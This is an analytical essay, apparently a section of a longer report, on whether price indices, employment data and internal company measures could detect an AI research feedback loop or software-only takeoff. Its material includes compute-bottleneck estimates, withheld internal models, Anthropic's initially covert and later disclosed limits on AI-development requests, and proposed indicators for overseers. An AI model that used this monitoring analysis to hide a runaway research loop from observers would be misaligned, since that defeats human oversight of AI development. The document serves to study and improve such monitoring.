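Erdil and Barnett's fivefold limit on research speed depended on an elasticity of substitution taken from manufacturing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself, using data on staff, pay and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. An elasticity above 1 would mean that careful thought, such as designing better experiments, can replace chips fairly easily.

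Computing became much cheaper over that decade, relative to researchers. If companies can easily substitute one for the other, they should have responded by using far more computing per employee. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted this equation, where σ is the elasticity:

ln(research computing per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of computing) + constant

The estimated elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers is 2.58. At that value, a doubling of wages relative to the price of computing goes with about six times as much computing per employee, so computing and researchers are good substitutes.

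But the equation doesn't account for the growing size of AI models. Researchers may learn little about a 2024 model from an experiment that taught them a lot about a 2018 one. In their other version, Whitfill and Wu count how many experiments a company could afford to run at close to the size of the best current models. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if researchers were of little use without experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, a negative value that is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing without more experiments.

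Neither estimate is reliable, partly because there are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. The 2.58 uses better data, but if its equation were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer so drastically. The −0.10 has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing and assumed that it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant for every company in every year, even though that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship they wanted to measure. Newer evidence from TasteVal slightly favours substitution, since Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the chip time that the best human experts did. But those experiments ran on one chip, and the bottleneck argument is about experiments that need thousands.

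If the elasticity is 2.58, a shortage of chips wouldn't stop a software-only takeoff, and the eleven-week case remains possible. If it is near zero, a takeoff requires that ideas become easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Otherwise, research would speed up until there weren't enough chips to run more experiments, and further progress would depend on new chips. Prices would have plenty of time to respond, but there would be no software-only takeoff to detect.

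A 2026 simulation by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek suggests a longer timescale. With full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, it produces explosive growth within six years. That would leave time for dozens of model releases and several rounds of salary reviews. But with so little automation outside software research, growth could take off before AI displaced most translators, accountants and support staff, and while a service index had barely moved.

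### From first use to a changed price

The release lag is the time between a company's first internal use of a model and its sale to customers. Companies seldom publish the first date, but other dates sometimes set an upper limit on the lag. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model's knowledge runs to June 2026, and it went on sale on September 1. The finished model was therefore at most about three months old at launch, although Anthropic's staff may have used earlier versions before that.

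A lag of fixed length hides more progress as research accelerates. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic in October, 1.9 times the historical rate, a three-month lag hides progress that would previously have taken nearly six months. At ten times the historical rate, the same lag would hide two and a half years' worth.

Some delays come from government action rather than research. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, it disabled the model for all customers after the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The Free Press Journal reported that the model returned on July 1.

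Adoption can begin before a launch, because companies often give large customers early access. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had completed a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. Clients buy this kind of well-specified coding, but Stripe would have used its own team, so the time saved did not reduce payments to freelancers.

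Most clients take longer to adopt a new model because they have to hear about it, try it on their own work and decide who will check the results. Confidential work can require another approval, since Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. Meanwhile, the models keep changing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated July 24, and Fable 5.1 followed less than six weeks later. A firm that spent three months evaluating Fable 5 would have decided after Anthropic had released a better model.

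Prices adjust last. On freelance platforms, demand fell within months of ChatGPT's release, but the strongest signs that clients cared more about price came more than two years later. Contracts can also delay price changes, since a support contract may fix its rates until it expires.

Suppose, for illustration, that the release lag is three months, adoption takes another six, and prices take six more to adjust. The table combines this schedule with Eth and Davidson's assumption that the first doubling takes a month, and shows software efficiency as a multiple of its level when the loop began.

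| r | Model goes on sale (3 months) | Clients adopt it (9 months) | Prices change (15 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 | 27 | 70 |
| 1 | 8 | 512 | about 33,000 |
| 3 | No finite value | No finite value | No finite value |

With an r of 3, the formula reaches infinity after about 12 weeks, so the real process would hit some physical limit before the first sale. With an r of 0.7, prices change while the loop is still running, but by then each doubling takes about six months. The observer would be warned only after the loop had produced most of its gains and was slowing down.

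The table is too pessimistic in starting at full automation, since companies sell useful models long before that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, reported that AI had not yet caused a sustained doubling of the company's research pace. If research takes years to go from partial to full automation, each intermediate model has time to reach clients, and prices are most likely to give a warning during those years.

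### Models that stay inside

The release lag has no upper limit, because a company may decide never to sell a model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, including Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, according to ITPro. Anthropic was worried about the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. A copywriter has no use for that skill, but the restriction covered the whole model, so copywriters and their clients went without its other improvements.

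Two months later Anthropic found a way to sell most of the model's abilities while holding back the dangerous ones. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and pass risky ones to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at the launch that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of these safeguards removed, and only vetted users can access it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI also reserves unrestricted use of its best hacking models for vetted researchers and partners. These restrictions hardly affect the price of translation, because Fable 5 already offers everything a translator's clients would want from Mythos 5.

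Keeping a model internal would affect how soon its gains reach the market. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

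The report relies on insiders' accounts, so it doesn't establish how large the gap is or how long it will last. But it makes premise 4 of the argument, that research gains reach customers late or not at all, more plausible than it was when Fable 5 came out. The companies' motives matter little for prices, because a withheld model has no effect on the market whether the company is being cautious or trying to get ahead of rivals.

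### The limits on AI-development work

Anthropic also tried to sell a model while holding back its skill at AI research. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the original terms from the system card of June 9. They covered requests aimed at developing frontier language models, and gave three examples:

- pretraining pipelines, the systems that run the first and longest phase of a model's training;
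- infrastructure for training across many machines;
- the design of specialised AI chips.

Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less well, and users wouldn't know. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by altering prompts, steering the model's internal activity, or making small changes to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

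Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected their complaints, many of which were about the secrecy. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected instead that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried. Anthropic apologised the next day for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible.

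The revised card, dated June 11, has the same three examples but a different method. Flagged requests now go to an Opus model, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted into the switch to Opus. Anthropic explains it doesn't want to speed up other developers who may lack adequate safeguards, and says the limits should not affect the vast majority of AI research. The changelog in the June 25 revision of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists no further changes to the limits. A later Anthropic support page shows similar limits for Fable 5.1 and adds kernel development (writing the low-level programs that run on AI chips) to the examples.

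The safeguards never restricted ordinary programming. They applied to customers but not to Anthropic's own researchers, who used Mythos 5 extensively before its release. Someone who buys a website or a small custom model would probably never encounter them. The customers most likely to notice are companies building rival frontier models, and those companies don't hire for that work on Upwork. A limit like this can widen the gap between the AI research that happens inside a company and the research its customers can do, while barely affecting the price of any common service.

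### Moving chips from customers to research

A chip that answers a customer's question can't run an experiment at the same time. As AI gets better at research, an hour of chip time becomes more valuable to the research team, so a company may decide to serve fewer customers. The case for doing this is strongest if Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate is right, because additional AI researchers would then be useless without more experiments.

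Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips to serve customers and 40% for research. Moving half of the customers' chips to research would give research 1.75 times as much computing as before. Moving all of them would give it 2.5 times as much, but the company can make that gain only once. Moving half would also halve the supply to customers, and if their demand has an elasticity of 1, the price of AI would double. A research feedback loop could therefore make AI services more expensive, while someone watching for cheap AI would expect prices to fall.

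The effect on human work would usually be small. In the earlier brochure example, if clients accept 41% of attempts, doubling the AI's price from $10 to $20 raises the average cost of trying the AI first from $276 to $286. The AI would have to cost more than $134 per attempt before clients were better off going straight to the designer. Long programming tasks are more sensitive to price, since a single run can cost thousands of dollars. Rationing could have a larger effect than a higher price, because a client who can't get the AI at all has to hire someone.

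Better software can completely hide a shift of computing from customers to research. Fable 5.1 matched or beat Fable 5 on agentic coding tests at roughly half the cost per task. If that means half the computing, Anthropic could have moved half of its customers' chips to research while completing as many tasks for them. There is no evidence that it did, but an outsider would have had trouble telling from the price list. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the base price stayed at $10 per million tokens the model reads and $50 per million it writes, and Anthropic cut the charge for reusing already processed text by 75%.

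Rationing is just as ambiguous. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks after the June launch, then charge separately for it until it had enough capacity. When the model came back in July, most subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it for a week, and then had to pay extra. Anthropic said at the launch that demand would be very high and hard to predict, which is entirely believable. But a company quietly giving its chips to researchers could have imposed the same limits and given the same explanation.

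### Reasons to sell anyway

AI companies have strong reasons to keep the release lag short. They need money for chips, and selling a better model is the obvious way to get it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing to go public. To launch sooner, it accepted overcautious classifiers that block some harmless requests. It charged less than half as much for Fable 5 as it had for Mythos Preview.

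Competition adds to the pressure to release models and weakens the effect of secrecy, because prices respond to the best AI that anyone sells. If one company keeps a model internal and a competitor releases an equally good one three months later, the first company has delayed the effect on prices by only three months. A gain in ability can stay out of prices for long only if every company that has it holds it back, or if one company is far ahead and keeps its model internal.

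A fast takeoff could put one company far ahead. It would also make revenue less useful, because chips bought with that money may not arrive for a year. If the takeoff lasted eleven weeks, they would come too late, whereas the company could immediately move the chips now serving customers to research. Over six years, the new chips would be worth having, and a company that stopped selling would fall behind. Selling also lets rivals train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic's classifiers are designed to block. The incentive to sell is therefore weakest in fast takeoffs, which also leave the least time for prices to adjust.

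A company might not recognise such a loop in its first weeks, though, and would probably keep serving customers until it did. Contracts could keep it selling for longer, but it could meet most of them with its existing models, from which buyers would learn nothing about the new ones.

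## What a broad price index can and cannot reveal

A price index of cognitive services, used as a test for a research feedback loop, can give a positive result when there is no loop and a negative result when there is one. How much to trust the result depends on how common each error is, and averaging prices into an index causes one of them.

### Dilution

Imagine that research-like work, such as machine-learning engineering, makes up 1% of the basket. AI halves its price and every other price stays where it was. The index falls by

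0.01 × 50% = 0.5%.

If research-like work became completely free, the index would still fall by only 1%.

A 0.5% fall in the index is hard to notice if the index often moves that much anyway. Suppose a basket holds 100 equally weighted services, and each price typically moves by about 5% a quarter, independently of the others. Most of these movements cancel out, so the index typically moves by 5% / √100 = 0.5%. If the price of one service halves, the fall is easy to see in that service's own series, where it is ten times the usual movement. But it lowers the index by only 0.5%, and a fall at least that large would happen by chance in about one in six quarters.

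Averaging many prices makes it easier to detect AI getting better at everything. If all 100 prices fell by 3%, no single series would look unusual, but the index would move by six times its usual amount. A broad index therefore detects general improvement well, but it is poor at detecting improvement in research skill alone, which is the kind to expect if research skills transfer weakly to other work (premise 3 of the argument).

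American payroll records show a real case of dilution, in jobs rather than prices. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP, and sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

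Those exposed jobs had made up about 57% of the age group's employment, and the age group was 7.4% of all employment in a similar ADP sample described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). So the 11% fall took about

0.074 × 0.57 × 11% ≈ 0.5%

off total employment, which still grew by about 6%. Someone who watched only the total would have seen nothing wrong.

### What a price fall is worth as evidence

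Now suppose that the index does fall markedly. Start with a 5% chance that a loop is under way, and say that a marked fall has a 50% chance of happening with a loop and a 40% chance without one. (All the probabilities here are illustrative.) After a fall, the chance of a loop is

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.4) ≈ 6%.

The table compares this with a better-targeted measure.

| Measure | Chance of a signal with a loop | Chance of a signal without one | Chance of a loop after a signal | Chance of a loop after no signal |
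|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad price index | 50% | 40% | 6% | 4% |
| Better-targeted measure | 60% | 10% | 24% | 2% |

The second measure is much more useful, almost entirely because it has fewer false alarms. Raising the index's detection rate from 50% to 60% would increase the 6% to only about 7%. Cutting its false alarm rate from 40% to 10% would increase it to 21%.

Waiting for more data from the index helps only slowly. Each price fall multiplies the odds of a loop by 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25, so an observer who began at 5% would need fourteen falls in a row, or three and a half years of quarterly data, to get past 50%. The better measure would need two signals. The estimate of fourteen falls is also optimistic, because it treats them as independent, and a single cause such as a recession can push prices down for several quarters.

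### False alarms

The 40% in the example is high because ordinary AI progress also lowers prices, and even a careful measurement of falling prices cannot separate the effects of ordinary progress from those of a loop.

Many other causes have nothing to do with AI. A recession reduces demand for most services at once, so its effects don't cancel out in an average as the independent movements above did. Interest rates are another obvious candidate, because US rates began to rise in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and found little evidence that interest rates explain the employment gap. Occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, and adjusting for interest rates left the estimated gap between the most and least exposed young workers at about 18 percentage points.

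A tax change that took effect in 2022 stopped American companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software, which may have discouraged them from hiring programmers. Anyone who saw demand for programmers weaken in 2023 could easily have blamed AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap for young workers when they leave out computer occupations or technology firms, so the tax change can't explain all of it. A price index for coding alone wouldn't allow this check because it would cover no other occupations.

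The choice of starting date can also exaggerate a fall. During the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose relative to the least exposed, reaching about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020. It has since dropped by about 30 points, leaving it about 17 points below that level. Measuring from the peak would therefore overstate the fall from the 2018–2019 level by about three-quarters.

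Offshoring looks much like automation in price data. If an insurer moves its call centre to a cheaper country, the price of support falls, though no AI is involved. In *AI and the US labour market*, a European Central Bank study, Moder and Pommer (2026) warn that researchers can mistake offshoring for an effect of AI, and they allow for differences between industries to reduce the risk. Changes to freelance platforms can also look like an effect of AI. If a platform begins to show the cheapest bids first, the average accepted bid will probably fall even though nobody's skills or tools have changed.

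The French Treasury's view, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), is that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment. Asking employers why they cut jobs doesn't settle the question either, because, as the Treasury notes, companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

### Missed signals

A loop can also run without moving the index. If AI research skills transfer poorly to other work, most services would be unaffected, and a company that keeps its best models for internal use would delay or prevent the effect. Rising demand can hide an effect that does reach the market. In the earlier brochure example, clients' extra orders reduced the fall in designers' prices from 12% to about 4%.

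Wages are a particularly poor early indicator of AI's effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay moved similarly in exposed and unexposed occupations while young workers' employment diverged by about a fifth. Moder and Pommer found a similar pattern in official US statistics. Between 2019 and 2025, employment grew by about 15 percentage points less in jobs at high risk of AI substitution than in low-risk jobs, but wage growth did not differ significantly. Employers may be slow to change pay. AI might also be raising pay in some jobs by removing their easier tasks, and lowering it in others by removing tasks that used to need an expert.

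A firm that stops hiring juniors can also see its average salary rise without giving anyone a raise, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at people who stayed in their jobs and at new hires. Pay for those who stayed had grown slightly more slowly in exposed occupations. The data cover only base salaries, so a cut in bonuses or shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs, would not show up.

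Businesses may keep the savings from AI instead of passing them on. Genre and Parpais describe a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. The firms expected larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment, but no significant fall in their selling prices. If they are right, an index of business prices would stay nearly flat even as the work behind them changed a good deal.

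Some work leaves the market. When someone translates a letter with a free chatbot instead of paying a translator, there is no invoice for a price index to record. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) estimates that the US consumer surplus from generative AI is $172 billion a year. Consumer surplus is the difference between what people would be willing to pay and what they do pay, so by definition prices do not include it.

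AI can also push prices up. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that data centres have driven up the price of memory chips. Software prices have risen too, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. These increases were large enough to raise headline inflation. An index that mixed software subscriptions with human services could therefore rise while AI progressed rapidly.

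### The Takeoff Tracker

Nobody publishes the index of cognitive services imagined here, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab does track a broad set of indicators for an AI-driven economic takeoff. Its Takeoff Tracker, launched in June 2026 and soon renamed the Transformation Tracker, follows twelve series for the US economy. The idea comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who in 2021 proposed six signs of an approaching "economic singularity" and concluded that it was not near.

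*Tracking the economic singularity* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) grades each series by first fitting a trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019. It then simulates many paths the series could have taken after 2019 if it had only fluctuated around its 2010 level, and compares the series' average over the past year with those paths. An average at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one from the 80th up to the 95th counts as mild evidence. An average at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory, and the rest are neutral.

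These were the grades on July 1, 2026:

| Series | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Growth in output | Neutral |
| Growth in total factor productivity (output not explained by more labour or capital) | Neutral |
| Growth in output per hour worked | Neutral |
| Real interest rates | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Capital's share of spending on electronics, along the whole supply chain | Neutral |
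| The highest such share in any industry | Neutral |
| Computing and similar equipment, as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software, as a share of software and R&D assets | Mild |
| Software and R&D, as a share of business assets | Strong |
| Growth in energy consumption | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild |

At the launch in June, seven series were neutral, three mild and two strong. By July, real interest rates had moved from neutral to mild, and the other series were unchanged. The lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation on either occasion.

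The two series with strong grades were already rising before 2019 and have continued to rise. The lab compares them with their 2010 level instead of their earlier trend, so a series can earn a strong grade without any change of direction. The lab chose this method deliberately because it considers a persistent trend to be some evidence. That is reasonable for tracking a long shift from labour to capital, but it makes the grade nearly useless for dating a sudden change inside AI companies.

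A series that only fluctuated around its 2010 level would still get a positive grade, mild or strong, 20% of the time, so about 2.4 of the twelve series would be expected to have one by chance. In July, six did. That excess isn't strong evidence of a takeoff, because two of the six grades come from old trends and several of the series tend to move together.

The bigger limitation for the research loop is that none of the twelve series measures the price of human work. The supply-chain shares and the energy series would be good at detecting machines that build more machines, because that requires factories and power, but a software-only takeoff might barely affect them. The lab says it tracks direct economic impact instead of more speculative leading indicators, so the tracker should lag by design.

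Real interest rates are a partial exception. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so they demand more interest, and rates can rise before any growth occurs. But rates would rise for this reason only if investors knew or suspected that the loop was running, and rates also rise for many other reasons.

Economists can draw opposite conclusions from even a single broad series. The tracker grades US productivity growth as neutral. Carollo and colleagues agree that productivity has grown faster in recent years, but they think most of the increase began before generative AI could have caused it. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas looked at newly revised figures in March 2026 and concluded that they did show signs of gains from AI. Since economists can't agree on whether AI has raised productivity, the same figures are unlikely to show how AI companies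 do their research.

### Young workers, in America and elsewhere

Employment studies divide the economy more finely than the tracker, and they have found more. The gap for young Americans has kept widening, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. It comes from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs have not become more likely to leave or lose them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The falls are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it as a collaborator. Interest rates and remote work wouldn't obviously produce this difference between occupations.

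The size of the gap is uncertain. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for this, their estimate falls from 18 percentage points to 9. The adjustment may remove the effect of a separate problem, such as pandemic damage to education, but it may also remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is especially good at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach.

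The gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was not clearly different from zero. According to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the researchers' summary of their study, the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and is partly due to revisions to the survey's weights.

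Evidence from other countries is mixed. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that since late 2022, French employers have cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in others. Fewer people in France are also leaving their jobs, and firms that use AI intensively have about as many staff as other firms. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites research that found weaker hiring of exposed young workers in the US and the UK. In the wider euro area, Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms that use AI more heavily tend to expect faster employment growth.

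Denmark provides perhaps the hardest result to reconcile with the view that AI is reducing junior employment. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age as in America, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI were replacing juniors one firm at a time, junior employment should have fallen more at the firms that encouraged its use. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger did find this in America, where junior employment dropped sharply at firms that adopted AI. Lambert and Schindler attribute the decline in junior hiring to remote work.

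If later research proved that AI caused the whole 19% gap, that would be important news about the labour market, but it would barely help answer the question about research. ChatGPT and its successors could have discouraged firms from hiring juniors even if no AI system had ever contributed to AI research.

### Research automation in the same months

Work inside the AI companies changed quickly in 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development led by AI under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Between March and October, OpenAI's agents doubled their unaided success rate on research tasks of two to four hours. Over roughly the first half of that period, the employment gap for young workers kept widening slowly, as it had for years, and one of the tracker's twelve series rose one grade.

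So AI can take over a large part of research work without having a recognisable effect on broad measures. This is unsurprising, because so few people do this work and their employers don't sell it. An observer would not have guessed from the tracker or the payroll data that the share of Anthropic's research led by AI had jumped to 26%.

A full takeoff might be easier to see in a broad price index. METR estimated in October that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate, with people still directing the work. A process that multiplied research speed by ten, or produced an AI that could do a researcher's entire job, might affect the economy in ways that a doubling does not. If Epoch AI's Erdil and Barnett are right, an AI with that much independence could also do most office work, and companies would have a strong incentive to sell it.

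The comparison is also incomplete because the economy has had little time to respond. With the fifteen-month lag assumed earlier, a research gain from spring 2026 would reach prices in summer 2027, so the flat readings of mid-2026 may be the start of a delayed response. At the time of those readings, AI was doing much more of the research than before, but no runaway loop was known to exist. The readings therefore don't show that broad measures failed to detect a takeoff.

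### When broad prices would be informative

Broad prices would respond to a loop most reliably if research skill transferred strongly to other work, companies released their models quickly, and the loop were slow enough for clients and wages to catch up. Strong transfer would lower the prices of many services together, so the change would be less diluted in the index. Quick release would bring the gains to market. A slow loop, lasting perhaps six years, would give prices time to adjust even with a lag of fifteen months.

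Strong transfer and quick release also let ordinary progress lower the prices clients pay. Suppose they raise the chance of a marked price fall from 50% to 90% if a loop is running, and from 40% to 70% if it isn't. Seeing a fall would still raise a 5% estimate that a loop is running to only about 6%, so falling prices would remain almost worthless as a warning. Seeing no fall would be fairly reassuring, because it would lower the estimate to less than 2%, compared with 4% under the original probabilities.

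A slow loop would allow a better test, because an observer could check whether prices were falling faster each year. Ordinary progress can cause a long decline, but it is less likely to cause one that keeps getting steeper. If a steepening decline had a 60% chance of appearing with a loop and a 20% chance without one, seeing it would raise the estimated probability of a loop from 5% to about 14%. The 20% figure isn't lower because accelerating investment in chips could produce the same curve.

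Stable prices are reassuring only if companies release their best models promptly. An observer can't confirm this from price data, because the data don't show when a company's own researchers began using a model.

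## Measures closer to AI research

An observer could learn about AI research from what AI companies spend on it. Most of that spending goes to computing and researchers, and research automation affects both, whether or not the same AI can translate a contract. Looking at spending avoids the mismatch of skills, but the figures can still be ambiguous.

### The pay of AI researchers

If AI does three-quarters of the research work instantly, as in the earlier example, an hour of a researcher's time supports four times as much research as before, so companies have good reason to pay more for it. Once AI can do the remaining quarter, a researcher is worth only what it costs to run an AI that does the same job, and pay collapses. A research feedback loop could therefore raise researchers' pay for years and lower it only once AI can do the research without them.

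A rise or fall in AI researchers' pay can have several causes. Pay rises when investors put a lot of money into AI and falls when they stop. Companies also pay researchers partly in shares, so a researcher's income can jump because the company's share price rises.

The gap in pay between senior researchers and machine-learning engineers might be a more useful measure. AI has so far taken over more of the engineers' work than of the senior researchers', so if it is automating AI research piece by piece, engineers' pay should weaken while senior researchers' pay is still rising. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that a widening spread in researchers' performance, which salaries might reflect, could be a sign of powerful AI tools. But a bidding war over a few famous researchers would also widen the spread in salaries.

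In a July 2026 study, METR treated $300,000 a year, or $150 an hour, as a reasonable starting salary for a junior AI researcher. This single figure can't show whether salaries are rising or falling, but it is a useful comparison for OpenAI's use of agents. In mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using AI at an annual rate of about $150,000 at list prices, or half a junior salary. By October the rate was about $600,000, or two junior salaries. The ratio of AI use to salary had quadrupled in about two months, and salaries rarely change that fast.

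Hiring may respond sooner than pay, as it did for young Americans in jobs exposed to AI. If AI companies follow the same pattern, they will hire fewer junior researchers well before they cut salaries.

### Teamsters and the motor truck

Pay can also rise because workers expect their job to disappear. *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) studies teamsters, who drove horse-drawn freight wagons in American cities before trucks replaced them. In the paper's model, people choose a trade when they are young and can't easily leave it.

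Suppose other trades pay $100 in each half of a career, and a teamster faces a 50% chance that trucks will cut his pay to $60 in the second half. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore interest.) A young man will become a teamster only if he expects to earn at least the $200 he could get elsewhere. The lowest starting wage *w* that attracts him is given by

w + 0.5 × w + 0.5 × $60 = $200,

so *w* is about $113. The extra $13 is what Cavounidis and colleagues call an obsolescence rent. Employers have to pay it before a truck has replaced anyone, because fewer young people are willing to enter the trade.

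The history fits this fairly well. Americans had registered about 10,000 motor trucks in 1910 and just over a million by 1920. Over that decade the number of teamsters fell by 17%, from about 422,000 to 351,000, and their average age rose. Men who were 20 in 1910 became teamsters at about two-thirds the rate of the decade before, while the oldest workers became more likely to enter the trade. By 1919, teamsters' wages had risen 8.1% relative to those in comparable trades such as carpentry and house painting. They then fell 19.8% in one year, and by 1930 about 178,000 teamsters were left.

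The wage evidence is weaker than the evidence on age. It comes from union pay scales in five cities, and the 8.1% rise is only marginally significant. Relative wages began to climb in 1917, when the United States entered the First World War, although the threat from trucks had been visible since about 1910. Cavounidis and colleagues accept that the war could have contributed, but they argue that a surge in freight doesn't explain the rise, because railway freight was roughly flat from 1916 to 1920, apart from a dip in 1919. This check is indirect, since teamsters mostly hauled goods within cities.

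They found a similar pattern in American jobs between 2005 and 2019. Employment growth was about 3.5 percentage points a year lower in jobs that a 2013 forecast rated as certain to be lost to computers than in jobs it rated as safe, but pay growth was about 0.4 points a year higher.

Researchers' pay could rise before it collapses for two reasons, and hiring helps to tell them apart. If AI is making researchers more productive, companies should want to hire more of them. If young people are avoiding the field because they expect AI to take it over, pay should rise while the number of researchers falls and their average age increases. In that case, pay would reflect young people's beliefs about AI, which may be wrong. A fast enough takeoff would not produce this kind of rise, because, as Cavounidis told MacLellan (2024) in *The unexpected sign that AI may soon take your job*, there will be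 no adjustment period and no obsolescence rent if AI takes jobs very rapidly.

### Training tasks written by experts

AI companies also buy work from outside specialists. A company might pay an engineer or a lawyer to write a difficult problem and a method for scoring the answers, then train a model on it. This market is closer to AI research than translation is, because what companies buy depends on what they are trying to teach their models.

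The price of a task is likely to rise as AI improves, even if experts' hourly pay stays the same, because a model learns little from tasks it can already solve. Suppose an expert earns $150 an hour and a useful task takes four hours to write, so it costs $600. If a better model learns only from tasks that take 40 hours to write, each costs $6,000. An index of task prices would rise tenfold with no change in an index of experts' pay.

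The kinds of tasks AI companies buy may be more informative than how much they pay for them. Heavy spending on tasks from accountants and translators would be some evidence that research skills transfer weakly to other work, and also evidence that companies are not neglecting everything except research. If the companies stopped buying research engineering tasks but kept buying the others, AI might have begun to write its own research tasks, or the companies might have switched to their own employees' work logs.

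The suppliers and the experts know this market best. It has few large buyers, so prices could fall for everyone if one buyer brought the work in-house.

### Five measures inside the company

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation and its effects, five of which bear most directly on a feedback loop. Headcount is the number of AI researchers, excluding people who build products or run the business. Time use is how researchers spend their time, which software would track by classifying what is on each person's screen. Compute allocation is how computing is split among training, experiments, and inference, which means running a finished model for customers or the company's own staff. Capital's share is the percentage of research spending that goes to computing. Compute efficiency is how much less computing it takes each year to reach the same test score.

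| Measure | What a loop would do | What else could move it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Lower it eventually, perhaps after a rise | Funding, the job market, a change of strategy | The company; outsiders roughly, from LinkedIn |
| Researchers' time | Shift it from doing research to directing and checking AI | New priorities | The company, if staff accept the tracking |
| Split of computing | Raise the share that runs AI for the company's own staff | Customer demand, investors' wishes, more efficient software | The company; outsiders can estimate only broad categories from spending |
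| Capital's share | Raise it | Larger training runs, chip prices, waste | The company |
| Compute efficiency | Raise it quickly, for years | Better data, larger training runs | Outsiders roughly, for published models; the company for the rest |

The split of computing between internal use and customers is probably the best of the five measures for detecting the start of a loop. A growing company runs more AI for both its customers and itself, so a rise in internal use alone is weak evidence of a loop. If internal use grows much faster than customers' use, business growth can't easily explain the difference. This measure would also detect a company quietly moving chips from its customers to its researchers, a change that could easily be missed in its price list.

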